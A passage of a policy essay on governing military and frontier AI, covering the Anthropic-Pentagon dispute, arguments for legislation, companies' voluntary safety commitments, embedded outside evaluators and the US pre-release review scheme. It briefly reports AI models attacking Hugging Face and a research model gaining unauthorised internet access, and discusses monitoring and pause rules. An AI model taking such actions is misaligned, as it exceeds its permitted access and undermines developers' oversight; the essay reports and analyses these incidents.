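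A company's limits may also change with its interests. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during a few months of bargaining with a valuable customer, and no outsider could have stopped it from giving up the last two. But it kept those two and lost the $200 million agreement and a great deal of other business as a result. That is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post, but it comes from one company run by its founders and is little guide to what their successors or competitors would do.

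### When a rival takes the contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the rupture. OpenAI said the deal contained the same two limits, but the company accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected. Tillipman reads the published wording as giving OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit a lawful use. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge as Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

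In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images for the military, and Google declined to renew its work on drone footage. Nolan recounts that Amazon and Microsoft took over that work.

Replacing Claude was only slightly harder. xAI's Grok was ready for the Pentagon's classified system in February, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams, though current and former officials thought it inferior and expected the switch to cause disruption. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon some months of trouble and perhaps deprived it of a better model, but it did not prevent either disputed use.

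One reply is that a developer can have good reason to stay out of something it cannot prevent. The theologians and many engineers who have turned down weapons work would presumably agree. This argument justifies the refusal, but refusing does not help the people whose data the government buys.

However, the refusal may have had some effect on the next deal. OpenAI could have signed without mentioning surveillance or weapons, but it told the public that it had secured Anthropic's two limits, probably in part because its own staff were signing letters about them. Developers might therefore compete over safeguards as well as price and quality, at least where employees are hard to replace and pay attention to the company's contracts.

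But Tillipman warns that if the government can respond to hard bargaining with a supply chain risk designation, companies have strong incentives to accept whatever terms it demands. A developer that refuses already expects to lose the contract to a rival, and now it also risks losing its other customers.

A developer's best protection is a model that the government cannot easily replace, as the NSA's adoption of Mythos soon after the designation suggests. A developer with such a model can refuse some uses and keep the government as a customer, but only until a competitor matches it.

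## The case for limits set by legislation

A customer can escape a developer's limits by switching suppliers, and limits set by an official last only until that official or a successor withdraws them. Many lawyers and advocacy groups therefore want Congress to set the limits. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. Writing a week before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, he objected that a defence secretary and a chief executive were settling the rules for military AI by haggling.

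People and groups that disagree on much else share this view. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reported on a joint letter to Congress from an AI safety nonprofit, the watchdog Common Cause and a libertarian student group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reports that even Amodei, asked about surveillance in an interview, said "I actually do believe it is Congress's job".

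### What is wrong with contracts

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman gives the most detailed argument against what she calls "regulation by contract". She starts from the fact that a contract binds only the parties who signed it. Anthropic's two limits covered only Claude, so they stopped applying when the Pentagon moved its work to other models.

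Outsiders often cannot read the full contract. OpenAI published only extracts from its February agreement with the Pentagon and did not say what type of contract it was. The company says the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", which would stop the Pentagon from loosening them later. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell how that provision works or who enforces it.

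The parties can also rewrite the terms whenever one of them comes under enough pressure. OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days. On 2 March, after a user boycott and the employees' open letter, Altman announced new wording, under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman points out that public backlash produced this change, with no formal legal review. The new clause is better for the public, at least on paper, but the terms could be weakened just as quickly, and the Pentagon will still be negotiating after the boycott has faded. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, argues more generally that people will treat safeguards as negotiable if contract pressure can remove them. Castro works for a think tank that takes corporate money, so this concern is not limited to critics of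 the industry.

Suppliers also have their own interests. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the military buys, tests and oversees products in which they have a financial stake. People who sided with Anthropic will not always like what other suppliers refuse to do. If xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a different president in 2029, for example, Rozenshtein thinks that president should be free to drop the company.

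### What is wrong with executive policy

The Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security in 2024, with a framework that prohibited some uses and required extra scrutiny for others. Less than two years later, Memorandum 11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum, a change the president could make without anyone's consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no comparable framework.

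The old safeguards were weak even while they were in force. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), agencies had broad discretion to waive them, for instance if a safeguard would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An administration can also weaken a policy without changing its text. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires testing, but the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of that testing.

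The civil liberties groups worry most about who decides what is lawful. ACLU and CDT cite two programmes from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001: the NSA's warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's use of torture. In both cases, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that the activity was lawful, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. This is good evidence against letting the executive decide what "any lawful use" covers, but it also complicates the case for legislation, because the groups themselves say that both programmes violated existing legal prohibitions. A new statute would need something the old ones lacked, such as a court that hears about a programme while it is running.

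### What a statute can add

Anyone can read a statute, and it binds every agency and supplier it covers until it expires or the legislature repeals it. For example, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill that the ACLU and CDT support as part of "a lasting legislative solution", would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Because the bill restricts data purchases, it would apply whether an agency analysed the data with Claude, Grok or an open-weight model on its own computers.

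Rozenshtein notes that Congress already regulates how the military buys and uses weapons. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and require or ban particular features in the systems companies sell. It could also require public reports on how the military uses these systems.

Judicial review is the hardest of these benefits to secure. ACLU and CDT describe how surveillance cases usually fail. The government often does not tell people that it has watched them. If they sue, it argues that they cannot show they were targets. If public evidence defeats that argument, the government invokes the state secrets privilege to have the case dismissed. A law that limited surveillance but left these defences in place would depend largely on the agency's own lawyers. Congress would also have to either require notice to the people affected or give an independent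 body access to the records.

### Limits on use, power over releases, or both

Supporters of legislation want different kinds of laws. EPIC, EFF, the ACLU and CDT mainly want limits on what the government may do with AI and personal data. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026), EPIC's surveillance director asks Congress to stop the government from buying personal data from brokers and from searching, without a warrant, Americans' messages collected under foreign intelligence law. Such a law would take power away from the executive.

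A law on releases would give the executive power, or at least provide a legal basis for the power it already uses. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and says that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) instead proposes an independent authority that would test advanced models and might license them. Only Congress can create and fund such a body.

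Both organisations also want limits on government use. The Brennan Center asks Congress to restrict autonomous weapons, require testing before and during use, and pass the bill on data purchases. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safeguards in the annual defence bill. A model can be too dangerous for public release and for unrestricted use by an agency, so the two laws are compatible. But a legislature short of time may pass only one. If it passed only the power over releases, the government could keep a model from everyone else while using it under rules no stricter than today's.

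Supporters also disagree about how strict the limits should be. Rozenshtein thinks intelligence agencies may need AI to analyse public information and that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some cases. He wants Congress to decide these questions and does not assume it would adopt Anthropic's answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI more ambitiously and Congress to write rules for high-risk uses. Castro would keep suppliers' technical safeguards as a backstop to the law, whereas Rozenshtein objects to companies constraining the government through how they design their products.

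### Would a legislature bind its own security agencies?

Legislatures often exempt security agencies from the laws they pass, as the EU did with military AI. Congress has written few laws on AI, and the Brennan Center says it "has done very little" about military use. In 2024 the House passed a bill against government purchases of data, but the Senate stopped it.

The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 provides evidence both for and against setting limits by legislation. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text would prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also require that humans be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the military keep records of how those weapons select targets. The Republican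 majority accepted this language, which came largely from two senior Democrats. But the same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those in bills from other Democratic senators. The House draft did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

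Much of the Senate text would turn existing Pentagon policy into law, as would a bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Critics could fairly say that Congress would largely be ratifying what the Pentagon already accepts, but even a modest law would guard against a Pentagon head changing the policy alone, which is possible while it rests on a directive.

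In 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's phone records programme, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which prohibited bulk collection of domestic data under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Scott cites this law as a real limit, but also as a warning, because agencies can now get around it by buying similar data from brokers.

Congress has most leverage when an agency needs its vote. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government target foreigners abroad, came up for renewal in 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how a bipartisan group held out in April for a rule that the FBI must get a warrant before it looks at Americans' information, and Congress extended the deadline by ten days. In June, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (CBS News) reported that the authority was about to lapse because Congress had not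 acted, though people disagreed about what a lapse would mean in practice. An expiry date forces security agencies to ask for a power again, but it does not limit data purchases, which agencies make without any such grant from Congress.

### Can a law keep up with the models?

Congress has left the data broker gap in a 1986 law open for decades, while frontier models change within months. A law that described what models could do in early 2026, or set a threshold based on those capabilities, might already be out of date.

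Some limits do not depend on what a model can do. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), a summary of Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill from her office, argues that some military decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would mean the same thing in ten years, however good the models became. The ban on data purchases would also stay applicable, since it does not mention any particular technique.

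Congress can also write a standard that does not need an amendment each time a new model appears. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that Slotkin's bill would require evidence that an AI system used for force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Someone would still have to choose realistic tests. The same article found that none of the main Senate bills fully defines "meaningful human control". An officer who approves hundreds of targets under time pressure might satisfy such a vague requirement while exercising little judgement.

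Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it can regularly correct its mistakes, but it tends to leave the technical work to the executive. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives the example of last year's defence act, which ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI systems it buys. The law's practical effect will depend on those rules. Congress also set up a steering committee on AI without giving it any dedicated staff or budget, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that the committee's senior members will delegate the work to subordinates and put off the harder policy disagreements.

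The speed of technological change is therefore a good argument against putting technical detail in a statute, but not against prohibiting a use or requiring a warrant. Congress's delay over data purchases has more to do with politics than with technology.

### Could a president abuse a power over releases?

The Center for American Progress gives the best examples of how a president might abuse control over model releases, although it wants Congress to grant a version of that control. Under the current unpublished scheme, an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. It could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the Brennan Center reports that the investor David Sacks, a former White House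 adviser, helped persuade the president to hold back an earlier version of the June order, and dropped his opposition after the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Some AI developers had also made large donations to the president or his projects while lobbying for exemptions.

Supporters of a statute reply that the president already has the power in practice, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. They argue that refusing to legislate would leave that power unchanged, while a law that required disclosure, set deadlines and allowed challenges in court would make it harder to abuse.

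This reply is persuasive about secrecy, since a published decision with reasons is harder to turn into a favour. It is less persuasive about the courts, because the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's designation was reviewing a decision made under a statute and still let Hegseth weigh the security risks. A president with an express power to restrict models might get similar deference, and would no longer have to stretch a law written for exports. To prevent this, Congress would have to define the danger narrowly, make the government prove it, and have each restriction expire unless a court or Congress extended it.

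An independent authority would put some distance between the president and each decision, but only if it kept its staff and budget. The Brennan Center notes that the administration has cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the new testing. Congress could first pass limits on government use, which carry much less of this risk because they give the president no new power over anyone.

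## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Until Congress passes limits of either kind, the public mostly has to rely on developers' promises. Developers have made formal promises about frontier models since 2023, so there is now a record to judge them by.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, with outside help, and to report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. The commitments remained in place after President Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI.

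The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding than a promise to test models, which takes some time and money. Each company agreed to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. Keeping that promise could require a company to give up its main product.

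### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each of the 16 companies on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

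The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The study also reports 22.9%, but the company scores it describes average 17%.) Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. This is worrying because a government that stole the weights could escape any limits the developer sets.

But a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The method can also produce scores that are too high. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents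 the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

Companies can also publish information that is of little use. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of what developers disclose, gave OpenAI a score of zero for explaining how it acquires training data. The company had said that the data included public information from the internet and material from partners and users, which gives readers very little information.

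METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used private evidence to check a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion rested partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reader scoring public documents would have given Anthropic credit for publishing the report and would probably have missed the miscounted answer.

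### Rewriting a promise that has become costly

Google's 2018 AI principles listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025 Google deleted the list and promised instead to follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Its executives cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". Five months later Google had an agreement with the Pentagon. The old list would have excluded some of the work that the Pentagon now wants from its suppliers, which Google can now judge case by case.

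Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for dangerous capabilities after safeguards were applied. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have changed the risks people face. It promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

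Anthropic changed the most prominent promise of the three. When it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would "delay" development if its leaders believed both that it led its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors went ahead. Anthropic made this change the same week it refused to drop its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

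Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its promise was valuable because it did not depend on what they did. A promise to be careful if others are careful is weakest during a close race, when companies are most tempted to skip precautions. Kaplan may still be right that a pause by one careful company would mainly let less careful ones take the lead. All three companies did at least publish their changes, so customers and staff could object.

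### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies have also made sacrifices. Anthropic lost its Pentagon agreement over its usage policy, and OpenAI stopped work on some of its most valuable models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that by July the company had paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed.

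In August, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) for the latest models it meant to release. SmarterX, an AI education company, reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold and that expanded monitoring would take about 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models. Under new rules described by Fortune (2026), automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run.

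OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company gave this account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

No law required any of these pauses, and competitors kept working. OpenAI's published framework seems to have had some influence on the August pause, since the company had early evidence that its next model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, and it was rewriting the framework at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not think it needed a similar pause, because its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for one. Outsiders could not tell from the two companies' statements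 whether Anthropic had better safeguards or OpenAI was being more careful.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. In its four points, the companies mainly promise internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The president told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

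The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

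These terms improve on those of 2023, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But a company can easily hire one, and the published deadlines do not specify what an auditor must be allowed to see. The government's role in the accord is also awkward, because Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates. He helps to supervise the companies' safety promises and also wants them to accept his department's terms.

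### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed in October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six received company equipment and office space.

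In its first large assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

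The evaluators could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it was more reassuring than the private one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

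The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a sensible reason when the subject is how to build AI faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where redactions affected them, but readers have to take those statements on trust.

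Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR contradicted its host in print two months later, which counts against the charge that it is too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish, whereas a bank supervisor represents a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does.

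### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, but it may not publish any results about such models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was also used only in-house. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on the findings,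 will receive them in full.

Apollo Research has better terms for its work inside OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, whose subjects include internal use of models. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined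 to confirm something.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than auditing.

OpenAI may also delay publication. The principles it set out in September include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company has broken a promise, especially if the delay lasts until after a model's release.

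NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. OpenAI has probably met its commitment under the accord, which requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, but it has not met the commitment Altman made.

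### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the announcement of the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told the Associated Press that the three had committed a "breach of trust" by violating its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety.

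Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it. He may have shared something he had no right to, or OpenAI may have punished him for being too open. Nobody outside the company has published enough evidence to show which is true.

The dismissals could weaken outside checking even if OpenAI was right about the facts. An evaluator who spends a few weeks in a large company depends on employees to mention tests that were quietly dropped or warnings that managers ignored. Employees who have seen a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR will probably be more cautious, and any legal protection for whistleblowers may not cover such informal conversations. NPR quotes Korbak's view that OpenAI now wants to "quietly walk back"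 Altman's promise.

### When a promise gains legal force

If one of the accord's six signatories has no auditor on 1 January, the accord itself provides no penalty, but other laws might apply.

American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used it against companies that break their published privacy policies. Facebook accepted a binding order in 2012 after one such case and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. To apply the same law to a broken AI commitment, the commission would have to show that the promise misled consumers about something that affected their choices. That is easier to show for a promise about consumers' private photographs than for a promise about an auditor. A company that announces a change of policy before acting on it, as Google did, probably hasn't deceived anyone.

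Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A developer that told shareholders it had an auditor when it had none could face a similar case. A statement that it "takes safety seriously" would carry much less legal risk, because courts often treat such assurances as too vague for investors to rely on. Both laws punish misleading statements but do not require the company to make its models safer.

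California's SB 53 comes closer to enforcing the promise itself, because it requires large developers to follow the risk frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whereas the Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth up to $200 million. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore have applied to a company that secretly ignored its promise to pause, but not to one that openly removed the promise from its framework.

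Where a company writes down a promise also affects how easily a government can enforce it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy SB 53 and the EU AI Act, but its risk procedures apply to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Altman made his promise of employee-like access in a post on X, where California would find it much harder to enforce.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary commitment backed by law. It sets out how developers can meet duties that the EU AI Act already imposes on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it, so it must show that it complies in some other way. A company that signs the code and then ignores it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their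 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

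## Whether the US release scheme is voluntary

Unlike the EU's code, the American scheme for reviewing frontier models before release has no published statute behind it. The executive order that created the scheme gave officials no power to demand that companies withdraw or hold back a model. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models and OpenAI held one back because the government wanted them to. Much of the scheme's force came from a directive that the Commerce Department issued ten days after the order, under its separate powers over exports.

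### What the June order asks of developers

The president had planned to sign Executive Order 14409 at a ceremony on 21 May. The White House postponed the signing over concerns that the order might hinder American competitiveness, according to a note by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The president signed a milder version privately on 2 June.

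Section 3 of the order tells several agencies to develop the classified hacking test that the NSA's director uses to decide which models are "covered". The director must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but does not need their agreement. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer may work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model after the government's early access of up to 30 days.

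The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over a month to launch. The order gives officials time to examine a model, but it sets out no procedure for approving or refusing its release and no consequence if they dislike what they find.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Alston & Bird took this as evidence that the administration still favoured voluntary cooperation. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much institutional machinery it created.

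The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give to agencies. The Commerce Department did not need section 3 for what it did next, because it already had authority over exports. The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the disclaimer and the department's action, which is fair as a political criticism.

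### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public earlier in June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with additional safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 was meant for selected organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered the company's own foreign employees. The *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records about the scheme, alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply.

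The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's note, helps explain why. Many people use a model through another company's software, which sends requests automatically. To block only foreigners, Anthropic and those companies would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. With so little time, switching the models off was probably the only safe way to comply.

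The government feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Anthropic thought the reported weakness was too minor to justify a recall. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

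Before launching Fable, Anthropic spent weeks working with American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. This resembles the early access that the June order invites, but it did not stop the US government from forcing the model off the market days after its release.

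Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos could go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained an extra safeguard in close cooperation with the government. A letter from Lutnick, which Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW summarised, shows that the company had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

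Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only protection against hacking, but the phrase could cover much more, including the model's output on politics. A published list of conditions would have made the meaning clear.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's letter about Mythos, while Fable was still off the market. Altman called it "bad news" that the government had asked for a "limited preview instead of the open access launch" the company had planned.

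OpenAI's and the government's roles in choosing the preview customers are less clear. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them, and a government disclosure in October supports their account. It lists 28 records that the government described as messages telling AI companies which partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) dates them from 25 June to 17 September, so the earliest came a day before OpenAI's announcement. The list does not identify the companies, and some of the early messages may concern Mythos.

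Nobody has published evidence that an official threatened OpenAI. The Center for American Progress infers pressure from the timing, since a competitor had just lost its best models in an evening. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI had already been briefing the government on its plans and might have accepted a short delay without being threatened, to stay on good terms with an important customer.

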